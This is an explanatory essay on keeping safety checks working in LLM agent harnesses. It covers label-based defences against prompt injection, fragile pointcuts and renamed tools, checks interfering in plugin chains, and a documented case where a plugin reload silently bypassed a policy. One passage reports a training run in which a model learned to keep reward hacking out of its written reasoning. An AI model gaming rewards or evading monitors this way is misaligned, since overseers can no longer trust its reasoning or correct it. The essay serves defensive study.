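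FIDES gives the planner more freedom. It hides a result in a variable only when showing the result would restrict the conversation further. The planner can query the isolated model for a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an email contains a request for a meeting, and a policy may allow the answer because an attacker can do little with one bit. The planner can also open a variable, which then adds restrictions to the conversation. In exchange, the guarantee covers only direct flows of data, so someone who can observe which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the data behind those choices.

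A more capable model uses these features better. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with label checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are now old, so current ones would probably fail fewer tasks because of confusion about variables. They still could not complete tasks that the policy forbids, such as a banking task that requires the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file.

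### Counting approvals as well as tasks

The planning model in FIDES has no information about the policies, so it may open a variable it doesn't need and lose permission to act. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, runs on top of FIDES and includes each tool's policy in the tool's description. The agent must also justify opening a variable and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. These changes did not alter the enforcement code.

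Kolluri and colleagues also objected to the way earlier studies had measured cost. Those studies compared a protected agent that could ask nobody for permission with an unprotected one that could do anything. In practice, many agents ask a person before each consequential action, and labels can show that some of those questions are unnecessary. With the model o3-mini, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed without any human approval was:

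| Agent | Completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Prudentia can also prompt a person to vouch for a document. If an email lists ten tasks, the employee can approve the email once instead of approving each action. The comparison assumes that people approve the right actions and refuse the wrong ones. This makes the agents that prompt most often look better than they should, since people who answer many prompts tend to stop reading them.

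All of this works for tools with predictable effects. `run_shell` can copy the customer list into a file called `notes.txt` without any of the list entering the prompt, and a later call can then send `notes.txt`. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, addressed this by following the data through the operating system:

1. Each shell command starts with the labels of the agent's conversation.
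2. A monitor records which files the command opens and adds their labels.
3. A network proxy holds each outgoing request and forwards it only if the labels so far permit that destination.
4. Changes to files go into a temporary layer. When the command ends, Flowsh applies them if the policy allows it or the user approves.
5. Flowsh stores the resulting labels with the changed files, so `notes.txt` would stay confidential in later sessions too.

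Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. On 17 office-style tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On a standard set of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task, and its completion rate was 9.7 percentage points lower. When no approvals were available, none of the test attacks on Flowsh succeeded, even when the attacker controlled everything the model wrote after the planted instruction.

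Flowsh is good evidence that developers can add tracking from outside, because the programs a command starts need no changes. The tracking is coarse, however. All those programs share one label, so a command that reads the customer list and then posts the canteen menu would need approval. The company still has to label its files, and the harness has to pass the conversation's labels to the shell.

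### Losing the information on the way

A harness can record the origin of a value correctly and still lose that record before the check runs, for instance when it reloads a plug-in. *Continuity* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) examines what happens when several separately built controls handle the same action. In its example, a policy gateway approves a payment to `alias:merchant:9`, a short name for a merchant's account. An adapter must then replace the alias with the real account number. A faulty or attacker-controlled adapter may write `bankacct:attacker` instead and sign the result.

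Every later check can pass because the signature is genuine, the tool is still the payment tool, and a permit issued after the replacement matches the attacker's account. No component has evidence that the account in the final payment belongs to the merchant the gateway approved.

Zheng and Yang's remedy gives each component an assume-guarantee contract, written `C = (A, G, P, M)`. A lists what the component may assume about its input, and G lists what it guarantees about its output. P lists the fields it must leave unchanged, and M lists the changes it may make, with a test for each. A component can rely only on guarantees that an earlier component has established. The adapter may replace the alias with an account, but it must attach a statement, signed by a trusted directory, that links the two. Software outside the adapter then compares the statement with both values. If the directory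 is wrong, the system will enforce the wrong account.

The researchers who built the Continuity system tested it against 32 kinds of fault in four settings, with 20 variations of each, or 2,560 attacks in all. A list of permitted tools stopped no harmful effects, and a gateway that also checked the origin of data let through 84.4% of them. The strongest partial combination of controls, a policy gateway with a permit for the exact final action, still allowed a harmful effect in 65.6% of the attacks. Continuity allowed none, completed all 700 legitimate tasks, and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for a decision.

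These percentages do not estimate how often real attacks succeed. The suite is deterministic and uses no language model, and Zheng and Yang chose the faults and built both the system and the weaker configurations. A perfect score means the program does what its design requires. The alias example is more persuasive than the numbers because it shows how two sound controls can fail together, and anyone can check the reasoning. It also shows why a provenance check is harder to add later, since every component between `read_file` and the mail server has to preserve the labels or justify changing them.

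### Could a classifier guess instead?

A company might not need labels if it uses a classifier that reads the whole conversation, including the employee's request, the customer list and the draft email. The classifier could recognise without labels that "our largest client in Leeds" comes from the list. Developers can attach it to an existing agent without changing the tools or the planning, and it may also have access to the model's written reasoning. Because it can also judge meaning, it could let the agent send the canteen menu after reading the customer list, whereas labels would block it.

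A classifier's guesses are less reliable when an attacker is trying to mislead it, because the attacker writes part of what it reads and can keep trying new wordings until one passes. Kolluri and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past a combination of two training-based defences every time, and past 12 other probabilistic defences with similar ease. Even without a determined attacker, the errors add up, as the misses of Anthropic's classifier showed. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, agents guarded by DynaGuard followed the rules in roughly 66% to 80% of ordinary runs, far better than with no guard but well short of a guarantee. Those tests used small agent models and rules about the order of calls, so a current classifier looking for leaks might do considerably better.

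Even a better classifier would lack information that never enters the conversation. If `run_shell` copies the customer list to `notes.txt` and a second command sends that file, the classifier has only the two commands and a harmless file name to go on. It could block the sending of any unexamined file, but that is the kind of blunt rule that labels were supposed to improve on.

Labels don't prevent honest mistakes with permitted data. If an employee asks an agent to send the accounts team the March report and it sends the February one, the labels won't stop it, because the team is allowed to see that report too. Kolluri and colleagues therefore claim only that labels can replace human approval as a defence against attacks. A classifier or a person is more likely to notice the wrong month.

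For the office agent, the choice depends on which risk worries the company most. If it is a careless summary, the company can attach a classifier to `send_email` now and accept some misses. If it is outsiders putting text into documents that the agent reads, the company needs labels from `read_file` onwards. It then has to rework how the agent plans or accept a drop in completed tasks like the one in Costa and colleagues' test, where the ordinary agent went from completing nearly all of its banking tasks to little more than a third.

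## When the program changes and the check silently misses

Whichever option the company chooses, its check will refer to functions such as `send_email` and `read_file`, which other developers will keep changing. The stability condition requires the check to keep selecting the right actions despite these changes. Koppen and Stoerzer (2004), in *PCDiff*, named the main obstacle the "fragile pointcut problem". Most pointcuts identify join points by names and positions in the base program's code, so an edit to the base program can change what a pointcut selects even if nobody edits the pointcut.

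In ordinary code, if a developer renames a function and forgets to update a call to it, the program will not compile. But a pointcut that names a missing function is still valid and simply selects nothing. Monteiro and Fernandes (2007) noted in *An illustrative example of refactoring object-oriented source code with aspect-oriented mechanisms* that many standard refactorings (edits that tidy code without changing its behaviour) are no longer safe in a program with aspects. In *Decoupling Adaptive Control in TeaStore*, Truyen (2025) still lists this problem among the limitations of aspects.

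Any of these small edits would disable or weaken `CustomerDataRule`:

- A developer renames `send_email`.
- A developer moves `send_email` from `OfficeTools` to a new class called `MailTools`.
- A developer adds another function that sends mail.
- A developer gives `send_email` a third argument, `cc`, for people who should receive a copy. The pointcut asks for a function with exactly two arguments, so it no longer matches.

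Stoerzer and Graf noted in *Using Pointcut Delta Analysis to Support Evolution of Aspect-Oriented Software* that programmers had recommended matching on a function's arguments as the more robust method. A pointcut that accepted any number of arguments would still match the function after the last edit, but the advice would inspect only `to`, so an outsider listed in `cc` would receive the customer data.

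### Lost matches and accidental ones

When a program changes, a pointcut can lose join points that it should select or capture others by accident. Koppen and Stoerzer illustrate accidental capture with an online shop. Its `ShoppingCart` class has the functions `addItem` and `removeItem`, and a security aspect checks that a customer may change the cart. The pointcut selects every function in the class whose name ends in `Item`. Later, a developer adds `showItem` so that customers can look at a friend's cart and choose a present. The pointcut selects this function too, so the aspect checks for permission to change the cart, and the friend who only wants to look gets an authorisation error.

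The office agent could suffer both failures in one afternoon. Suppose the company expects more mail tools and broadens its pointcut to cover them:

```
pointcut outgoingMail(String to, String body):
  call(String OfficeTools.*_email(String, String)) && args(to, body);
```

At first, only `send_email` matches, and the rule works. Then a developer renames the tool `send_message` because it now delivers chat messages too. The developer also adds another tool, `draft_email`, which saves a draft in the employee's own mailbox.

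| Function | Can it send data out? | Does the pointcut select it? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_message` | yes | no | the agent can email the customer list to anyone |
| `draft_email` | no | yes | the agent can't save a draft to an outsider that mentions a customer |

The program compiles because the developer's editor has changed every call in the harness to the new name, and the pointcut is still valid AspectJ. Later versions of the AspectJ compiler warn about advice that applies nowhere, but this advice applies to `draft_email`, so no warning appears. Tests of the two functions pass because one sends messages and the other saves drafts, as intended.

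In ordinary software, renaming a function often breaks programs that other teams have written, and someone investigates. An agent's model reads the list of tools in every prompt, so it calls `send_message` from the next request onwards. Meanwhile, an employee who asks for a draft to the consultant may see "Refused: customer data must not leave the company" and reasonably conclude that the rule is working.

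### Why safety checks suffer more than logs

If `ToolLog` stopped covering `send_message`, the log would no longer record new emails. It normally has a line for every call, so anyone looking for yesterday's emails would notice the gap and could probably fill it from the mail server's records.

`CustomerDataRule`, by contrast, lets nearly every email through unchanged. If one email in a thousand breaks the rule, the agent behaves identically with and without the check for the other 999. If the check stops matching, the first sign may be a leak, which nobody can reverse. Counting refusals doesn't help much, because a month without refusals could mean that nobody broke the rule or that the check never ran. Counting how often the check ran is more useful, but the company has to add that count deliberately.

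People complain about accidental captures but rarely about lost matches. The usual fix for an accidental capture is to narrow the pointcut, as Koppen and Stoerzer did for the shop, so a team that repairs its pointcuts only in response to complaints will tend to make them narrower over time.

### The evolution paradox

Tourwé, Brichau and Gybels described a wider consequence for aspect-oriented software development (AOSD) in *On the Existence of the AOSD-Evolution Paradox* (2003). Programmers adopt aspects partly to make software easier to change. But pointcuts rely on the base program's existing structure, so the aspects make that structure harder to change.

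The scattered version of the customer-data rule did not have this weakness, because a check inside `send_email` still runs after a developer renames the function. The aspect keeps the rule in one place, but a rename can disable it. Obliviousness adds to the risk, since nothing in the code of `send_email` shows the developer that the aspect depends on the function's name.

Tourwé and colleagues blamed pointcut languages that could describe join points only through the structure of the code, and called for more expressive ones. Ideally, a pointcut would select any function that passes data to the network, whatever its name. One proposed language treats the program as a set of facts and each pointcut as a query about them. Koppen and Stoerzer thought such work was important but noted that a compiler often cannot evaluate these queries before the program runs. They also expected programmers to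 maintain code with the old kind of pointcut for years.

### Comparing two versions

Koppen and Stoerzer's own remedy was a tool, also called PCDiff, that lists the advice that applies at each join point in two versions of a program and reports the differences. Let P be the old version and P′ the new one, let j be any join point that exists in either, and let advice(j, P) be the set of advice that applies at j in P:

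```
added(P, P′) = ⋃ over j of ( advice(j, P′) − advice(j, P) )
lost(P, P′)  = ⋃ over j of ( advice(j, P) − advice(j, P′) )
```

In the shop, comparing the versions before and after the change shows that the security advice now also applies at `showItem`. The programmer reads a few differences instead of every match in the program. In the office agent, PCDiff would report a new match at `draft_email` and a lost one at `send_email`. PCDiff identifies a call by the names of the functions involved, so a renamed function looks like one deletion and one addition. A person has to work out that `send_message` is the old function under a new name.

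The definition also misses new functions that the advice should cover but doesn't. Suppose a developer adds `reply_to_thread`, which sends mail but doesn't match `*_email`. No advice applies to it in the new version, and it did not exist in the old one, so both differences are empty and PCDiff reports nothing. Stoerzer and Graf acknowledged that it is much harder to automatically find matches a programmer expected but never got, because a tool would need information about what the programmer expected.

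Edits of this kind happen in practice. Stoerzer and Graf found that changes to the base program added or removed 12 matches in the source code of AspectJ's own development tools over about four and a half months. They did not report how many of these were mistakes.

Somebody also has to act on the report. The aspect's author cannot foresee every later edit, and the base programmer is not an expert on an aspect that may affect many other modules. Stoerzer and Graf proposed that quality-assurance staff run the comparison on each new version and report suspicious differences to both programmers. That arrangement suits a program built within a single company better than an agent whose tools, harness and rules come from three different companies.

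Wloka, Hirschfeld and Hänsel (2007), in *Tool-Supported Refactoring of Aspect-Oriented Programs*, built the detection into the refactoring tool, so a programmer could learn of an affected pointcut while renaming the function, which is better than learning of it on release day. But adding `reply_to_thread` is not a refactoring, so the programmer would have no reason to use the tool.

### Models, labels and tests

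*Managing the Evolution of Aspect-Oriented Software with Model-based Pointcuts* (Kellens et al., 2006) describes pointcuts that refer to concepts in a model of the program instead of directly to its code. Programmers first write the model, defining which functions belong to each concept, such as "tools that send data out". The model also contains constraints, which software checks whenever the program changes.

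For the office agent, the definition might be "functions whose names end in `_email`", with the constraint that every function using the mail server must belong to the concept. Renaming `send_email` or adding `reply_to_thread` would then violate the constraint, and the programmer would get an error message instead of a silent failure. However, someone has to write the model and keep it accurate, and the constraint catches only the routes its author thought of. It would not catch a tool that sends data through a chat service.

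Labels such as `@SendsDataOut` are simpler to implement. A label stays attached when a function gets a new name, moves to another class or gains an argument. But someone who writes a new tool may forget to label it. Frank Sauer also raised the objection that labels are themselves scattered all over the code, in a message that Ken (2003) quotes in *Philosophical Questions*, a thread on the AspectJ users' mailing list.

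AspectJ can also turn an expectation into a compiler error. Monteiro and Fernandes describe declarations that make the compiler object wherever a given pointcut matches. The company could use one to require all mail to go through functions that its rule covers:

```
declare error:
  call(* MailServer.send(..)) &&
  !withincode(String OfficeTools.*_email(String, String)):
  "Send mail only from functions the customer-data rule covers.";
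```

After the rename, `send_message` calls `MailServer.send` but its name doesn't match `*_email`, so the program no longer compiles. `reply_to_thread` would fail for the same reason. The declaration is easy to add and effective, but it relies on a pointcut that is also fragile. If the team switches to another mail library, the pointcut will match nothing and the error will never appear.

A test can avoid some of this dependence by starting from the full list of tools. Suppose the company has extended its rule to everything that can send data out:

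```
covered = {"send_email", "post_to_web", "run_shell"}
exempt  = {"read_file"}

for tool in harness.tools():
    if tool.name not in exempt:
        assert tool.name in covered
        assert refuses(tool, fake_customer_record)
```

A renamed or new tool is on neither list, so the test fails until someone decides which list it belongs on. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to maintenance. The last line tries to send an invented customer record through each covered tool and expects a refusal, to test that the check runs. For `run_shell`, though, a refusal shows only that the rule stops that one command. If a developer changes `read_file` to notify a document's outside owner, the test will still pass, because the tool's name is on the exempt list.

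### Names that other people control

The matchers in a coding agent's settings file are pointcuts on tool names and are at least as fragile as AspectJ's. Naming a tool the project lacks is not an error, because an employee may use the same settings across projects with different tools.

Many agents also use tools that run on outside servers, often through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting the two. Claude Code names each of these tools by combining the server's name, which comes from the user's configuration, with the tool's name, as in `mcp__mail__send_email`. If an employee renames the server from `mail` to `outlook`, the name of every tool on it changes, and a matcher for `mcp__mail__.*` no longer selects any of them. The harness still works, and the employee may not know the rule exists.

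The server's operator controls the rest. When the agent connects, the server supplies a list of tools with their names, descriptions and parameters, and the operator can change that list without any release by the company. Nobody compiles the agent and server together, so a compiler can't catch the change. The protocol also lets servers attach labels to tools, similar to `@SendsDataOut`, for instance to mark one as read-only. But according to its specification, developers should not trust these labels unless they trust the server.

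The company can apply Koppen and Stoerzer's idea here by saving a copy of the list it has reviewed. At every connection, it should compare the current list with that copy and block any tool whose entry has changed. Truyen describes a similar practice in Kubernetes, a system for running cloud software. Its controllers regularly compare the system's actual state with the intended one, so a missed notification does no lasting harm. However, operators also reword tool descriptions for harmless reasons, so the company's staff would have to approve many trivial changes.

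Comparing lists also doesn't show what a server does. The operator could change `save_note` to publish each note on a public page without changing its name or description. If the company compiled the program itself, someone could at least find that change in the code.

Changing a tool's description can also weaken a check, even if the tools that the check covers stay the same. Suppose a check covers `send_email`, and the operator of a file-sharing server adds "the quickest way to get a document to a client" to the description of `share_link`. The model may start using `share_link` where it used to call `send_email`. The check still matches every call to `send_email`, but fewer of the agent's actions pass through it.

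### A new model under the same checks

Replacing the model can have the same effect on a larger scale. In the notation used for coverage, B is the set of actions that would break a rule and N the set that the pointcut selects. Let T be the actions that the agent actually takes. An incomplete check can appear to work for months if

```
T ∩ B ⊆ N
```

meaning that every harmful action the agent happens to take is one that the pointcut selects. Suppose the old model always used `send_email` for outgoing messages. A new model, more skilled at the command line, may write a short script that collects the figures, formats them and posts them to the consultant's server in a single `run_shell` command. B and N are the same as before, but T has changed.

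PCDiff would find no difference here, because nobody has edited any code. To detect a change in behavior, the company would have to give both models the same tasks and compare their tool calls, which would reveal common changes but could miss rare ones. Alternatively, the company could make the check cover all of B, so that it no longer depends on how the model behaves.

Some checks depend on model behavior in ways that are harder to design out. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search that text for signs of a plan to break a rule. This depends on the model writing down the reasoning that matters. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it work partly outside the sequential reasoning typical of such models. A company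 that switched from an older model to one of this kind might keep its monitor running and catch fewer such plans, without seeing any error.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a loss of this sort that Google recorded in a small training run, which did not contribute to any model it released. In this type of training, a model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can learn reward hacking, which means finding shortcuts that earn a good score without properly doing the task. In a programming exercise, for example, it might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

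Google applied a penalty for shortcuts, and by accident the penalty also reached the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid it in two ways, by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the changes over the course of training:

| Measure | Change during training |
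|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Features of the solutions suggested that hacking had increased, although counting only the terms would have suggested that the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. This is only a rough estimate, because the features are an indirect sign of hacking.

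In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the decline, although comparing two runs can't rule out every other cause. Google cites the episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A monitor that read this model's reasoning would have relied on the model usually mentioning a shortcut when it took one. Nobody had promised to preserve that pattern, just as nobody had promised the author of `CustomerDataRule` to keep the name `send_email`. The people who ran the training changed the pattern by accident while working on something else, and the monitor would have kept running but detected fewer shortcuts.

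The two cases have different causes. A developer who renames `send_email` gains nothing from escaping the rule, so what the rule forbids doesn't affect how likely an edit is to break the pointcut. In Google's run, the penalty itself favoured the attempts it failed to catch. The nearest equivalent in programming would be a company that paid its developers a bonus for every function its security rules did not flag.

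When a pointcut misses `send_message`, the company adds the new name and the rule works again. But adding more terms to a penalty on the reasoning would probably have taught Google's model to avoid those terms too. A monitor whose results never influence training doesn't create this pressure, but it still depends on a regularity that other parts of the training may weaken.

Measuring the loss is also harder. PCDiff can list exactly which matches a program has lost, at least for pointcuts without runtime conditions. The share of silent hacks is a statistic, and Google could calculate it only because the solutions contained evidence of hacking independent of the reasoning. The share was 11.2% even at the start, so the regularity had never fully held.

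Sometimes the right measurement doesn't exist yet. Cheng noted that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a test of how far a model can control what appears in its written reasoning. The test did not exist when Google released that model. A company that carefully compared the model with its predecessor would not have had a score for this ability, so it would have had no warning that the new model's reasoning might be less dependable to monitor.

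## How checks interfere with one another

A check can keep selecting the right actions through every edit and every new model and still fail because of another check on the same call. Two checks interfere when the presence or order of one changes what the other does. The independence condition rules this out, so it matters as soon as an agent has more than one check. The office agent might easily have four on `send_email`: a log, a spending limit, the customer-data rule and a prompt that asks an operator for approval.

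### Checks that meet at one call

Douence, Fradet and Südholt (2004), in *Composition, reuse and interaction analysis of stateful aspects*, called two aspects independent if their pointcuts never select the same join point at the same time. Otherwise, the aspects interact, and somebody has to decide how to combine them. In one example, one aspect encrypts the arguments of certain calls and another logs calls. If logging runs first, the log contains the original arguments, which suits a log for administrators. For a log that ordinary users can read, Douence et al. ran only the encryption aspect on calls that both aspects selected, which kept those calls out of the log.

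In another of their examples, one aspect aborts the program on certain errors and another corrects certain errors. If the aborting aspect runs first, the program corrects only errors that are not fatal. If the correcting aspect runs first, it may correct an error that would otherwise have stopped the program. Both orders are reasonable, so a compiler can't determine which one the programmer wants.

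Two pieces of advice commute if running them in either order has the same effect. Aspects that only gather information commute with each other, so *Compositional Verification of Events and Observers* (Disenfeld and Katz, 2011) treats any number of them as running at the same instant.

An aspect that only observes calls can still give different results depending on whether it runs before or after one that refuses them. *Static crosscutting* in the AspectJ Programming Guide gives the example of `CountEntry`, which counts calls to certain functions, and `DisallowNulls`, which rejects those calls if their first argument is empty. The count includes rejected calls only if `CountEntry` runs first. Suppose the office agent may send 50 emails a day. If the counter runs before the customer-data rule, the agent can use up its allowance by retrying a refused email, without sending anything.

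### Checks that break each other's assumptions

Aspects can interfere even if they never meet at a join point, as Katz and Katz (2008), in *Incremental Analysis of Interference Among Aspects*, demonstrated. They gave each aspect an assumption P about the system it joins and a guarantee R about the result, much like the contracts that Zheng and Yang later wrote for agent components. Let S be the original system and S + A the system after developers weave in aspect A. Adding A and then B is safe if two statements hold for every S:

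```
1. If S satisfies P_A and P_B, then S + A satisfies P_B.
2. If S satisfies R_A and P_B, then S + B satisfies R_A.
```

In other words, A must not break what B assumes, and B must not break what A guarantees.

Their main example is a system with passwords. An encryption aspect encrypts each password as it leaves the login screen, and assumes passwords are sent from nowhere else. A recovery aspect emails a forgotten password to any user who answers security questions. If developers add the recovery aspect first, the encryption aspect's assumption is false. If they add the encryption aspect first, the recovery aspect breaks the encryption aspect's guarantee that every password travels encrypted. Each aspect is correct by itself, and the two share no join point and update no common variable.

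Katz and Katz suggested changing the recovery aspect so that it opens a version of the login screen where the user can set a new password. This works only if developers add the recovery aspect before the encryption aspect.

Sometimes two aspects conflict no matter which order they run in. In one example, a bank's cash machines have one aspect that guarantees the machine will eventually return every card and another that keeps stolen cards forever. Comparing the two guarantees reveals the contradiction before anyone examines the code. The bank then has to decide which guarantee gets an exception.

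### What static analysis can and can't show

Static analysis examines code or specifications without running the program. Douence and colleagues' test needs only the aspects, so if it finds them independent, the result holds for any base program, even after developers edit it. Katz and Katz proved that if their two statements hold for every pair of aspects in a library, in both orders, developers can add any selection of those aspects one at a time, in any order. A company that adds an eleventh check to its existing ten therefore only has to compare the new check with each of the others.

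Both methods can raise false alarms. An aspect that selects every call and decides in its advice whether to act, as the broad version of `CustomerDataRule` does, will appear to conflict with every other aspect that selects calls. Katz and Katz's method can also fail if a model of the program is too large to analyse or if an aspect's stated assumption is stricter than necessary.

The method also requires someone to write each aspect's assumptions and guarantees in temporal logic. That is feasible for a rule about the order of calls, but nobody can completely specify an operator's judgement or a classifier. If two checks work in only one order, the analysis is useful only while the harness keeps that order.

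### Declared and undeclared order

AspectJ lets programmers state the order. This line from the AspectJ Programming Guide gives precedence to any aspect with "Security" in its name, then to logging, then to everything else:

```
declare precedence: *..*Security*, Logging+, *;
```

One declaration may place aspect A before aspect B while another places B before A, as long as the two aspects never share a join point. Programmers can deliberately use such a pair of declarations to enforce the aspects' independence.

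AspectJ leaves the order of unrelated aspects undefined unless a programmer declares one. One of the language's designers gave the reasons in *change in runtime execution order*, a 2005 thread on the developers' mailing list. An alphabetical rule would have encouraged programmers to name aspects to control their order, and a random order would have made debugging miserable. The compiler therefore used a fixed order that was not part of the specification, and people came to rely on it without realising.

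The thread began because an update had changed that order. Andy Clement, who worked on the compiler, explained that the older version sorted advice by a text description that included the aspect's name, so in a small example aspect A's advice ran before aspect B's. The newer version sorted by position in the source file, which reversed the two. Ron DiFrango, whose program the update had affected, asked for a warning whenever the compiler had to choose the order.

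The compiler had such a warning by the following year, when *Why do advice-precedence warnings not go away?* (Moser, 2006) reported about a dozen of them. Both of Moser's aspects only added fields to a class and included them in its debugging output, where the order probably mattered little. *Detecting Precedence-Related Advice Interference* (Stoerzer, Sterr and Forster, 2006) found that undefined precedence can easily make a program incorrect, and presented an analysis to identify the cases where the order does matter.

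### A policy rule and an approval prompt on the same call

Suppose the office agent's company also wants an operator to approve each email to an outsider. An employee asks the agent to email the customer list to a consultant. `CustomerDataRule` forbids the email, but the operator knows the consultant and would approve it.

If the rule and the prompt are both around advice, and each calls `proceed` only when its check passes, the email is sent only if both checks pass. Their order then affects only the operator. If the prompt runs first, the operator may approve an email that the rule then blocks.

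Some harnesses use a chain instead. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
for check in checks:
    answer = check(call)
    if answer != "pass on":
        return answer            # "allow" or "refuse"
return default_decision(call)
```

The harness stops at the first answer. Suppose the rule answers only when it refuses, while the prompt always answers with the operator's decision:

| Order | Around advice with `proceed` | Chain that stops at the first answer |
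|---|---|---|
| Rule, then prompt | The rule refuses the email | The rule refuses the email |
| Prompt, then rule | The operator approves, then the rule refuses | The operator approves, and the email leaves |

In the last case, the rule is installed, active and correct, but the harness never runs it.

Putting the rule first fixes this example. But some harnesses also let the operator edit an action before approving it. If the rule runs first, it checks only the model's draft, and the operator might then add a customer's phone number that nothing checks. The rule has to run before the approval prompt so that the prompt can't bypass it, and again afterward to check the final text. A harness can do this, but its developers have to anticipate the need.

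### A settings change that bypassed the policy

In *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the dangerous order occurs in released software. They studied five harnesses: DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Claude Code, Deep Agents and Pi. Their main sample was fourteen plugins, packages of outside code that users add to a harness. Independent developers wrote all fourteen, eleven for DeepSeek Harness and three for OpenCode.

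DeepSeek Harness passes each tool call through a chain like the one above. The chain is made up of callbacks, which are functions that plugins register with the harness. By default, callbacks run in the order they were registered. Six of the eleven plugins contain an approval step that can end the chain and so prevent later policy checks from running.

Xia and colleagues combined two of the plugins. Governance sends tool calls to a policy service for a decision, and Tool Approval asks an operator. Governance has an observe mode for calibrating the policy and an enforce mode for applying it. The researchers put Governance first in the chain and confirmed that a test edit in observe mode reached the policy service. They then followed the documented procedure for switching to enforce mode and had the agent attempt five more edits. The policy prohibited one, allowed two and referred two to the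 operator. A program acted as the operator and would approve the prohibited edit if asked.

| What the researchers did | Edits that the policy evaluated |
|---|---|
| Put Governance first, in observe mode | 1 of 1 |
| Switched Governance to enforce mode | 0 of 5 |
| Disabled and re-enabled Tool Approval | 5 of 5 |
| Switched Governance's mode again | 0 of 5 |

After the switch to enforce mode, the prohibited edit went ahead as soon as the operator approved it. To apply a new setting, the harness removes the plugin and registers a new copy at the end of the chain. The switch therefore moved Governance behind Tool Approval, which returned its decision first. Disabling and re-enabling Tool Approval moved that plugin to the end instead. With the same final settings, the two plugins could protect the files or fail to, depending on which one the harness had reloaded last.

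Restarting the harness did not help. The configuration listed Governance first, but Tool Approval registered first in all 24 starts where the researchers recorded the order. According to the harness's base profile, the order of the list has no effect on loading. Each plugin registers when its code finishes loading, so a plugin that loads more slowly comes later in the chain.

Nothing in the harness reported the problem. Both plugins remained active, and the plugin manager gave no warning. Governance still blocked a forbidden read, because Tool Approval covered only edits. Xia and colleagues found the gap by checking each edit against the policy service's records. When they let five language models choose their own actions, the policy evaluated all 28 of the models' reads and none of their 28 edits.

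The quality of the agent's work also did not show whether the policy was still being applied. In one task, a model had to add a feature to a real plugin without breaking any of its 390 existing tests. It succeeded both with Tool Approval in the chain and with a different arrangement that kept the policy in use. After the switch, the policy evaluated none of the model's 19 relevant actions with Tool Approval in the chain, and all 44 with the other arrangement.

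The problem also occurred with other plugins. When the researchers replaced Governance with another policy plugin, Intutic, a configuration change had the same effect in all six runs. They also saw this effect when they replaced Tool Approval with a plugin called Edit Approval.

### Arrangements that held and repairs that failed

Xia and colleagues then compared ways of keeping the policy in use:

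| Arrangement | After a fresh start | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Governance with Tool Approval, unchanged | lost | lost |
| The harness asks the operator after the chain ends | held | held |
| Governance always registers at the front | held | held |
| Tool Approval waits until Governance has registered | held | held |
| AgentGuard replaces Tool Approval and passes calls on | held | held |
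| Governance changes mode without a reload | lost | held |
| Governance loads as a single file | held | lost |

Using the harness's own approval question removes Tool Approval from the chain, so an approval can no longer bypass the policy. This requires a read-only mode in which each edit needs wider permission, and it fails if another plugin ahead of the policy ends the chain. AgentGuard worked because its approval step passed each call on, so it did not matter that reloading the plugins sometimes put it ahead of Governance and sometimes behind. However, its code shows that its refusals do end the chain.

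The repairs in the last two rows each fixed one of the causes. Changing the mode without a reload keeps the existing order, including the wrong order after a fresh start. Loading Governance as a single file made it register sooner in the tested starts, but the next switch still moved it to the end. A developer who tested only the operation behind the original complaint would have accepted either repair.

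The right arrangement also depends on what the company requires. It may want only to prevent prohibited edits, or it may want the policy service to decide on every edit that goes ahead. More strictly, it may want the service to evaluate every attempt, including those that another check refuses, for instance to calibrate the policy. In one test, the researchers put a policy check after the whole chain. It prevented every prohibited edit but evaluated only four of six attempts, because the operator had already rejected the other two. That would be enough to protect the company's files, but not to measure how often agents attempt prohibited edits.

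### An approval that the harness remembers

In OpenCode, the problem came from saved approvals rather than the order of plugins. A plugin called Permission Reviewer applies the policy when the harness would otherwise ask the operator for permission. If the operator answers "always" instead of "once", OpenCode saves a rule that allows later edits without asking. According to its documentation, Permission Reviewer reviews only requests that still need an answer, so it ignores requests that a saved rule already allows.

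In four runs, the simulated operator answered "always" when asked to approve a harmless edit, and the next edit took effect without review even though the policy prohibited it. In two comparison runs, the operator answered "once", and the policy evaluated every later edit. Revoking the rule saved by the "always" answer restored the review. Review was lost and restored in the same way when five language models chose their own edits.

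Permission Reviewer and the saved rule both worked as documented. The mistake was relying on this plugin to enforce a policy that should override the operator. An operator who clicks "always" probably wants to avoid further prompts and has no reason to expect that this also turns off the company's policy.

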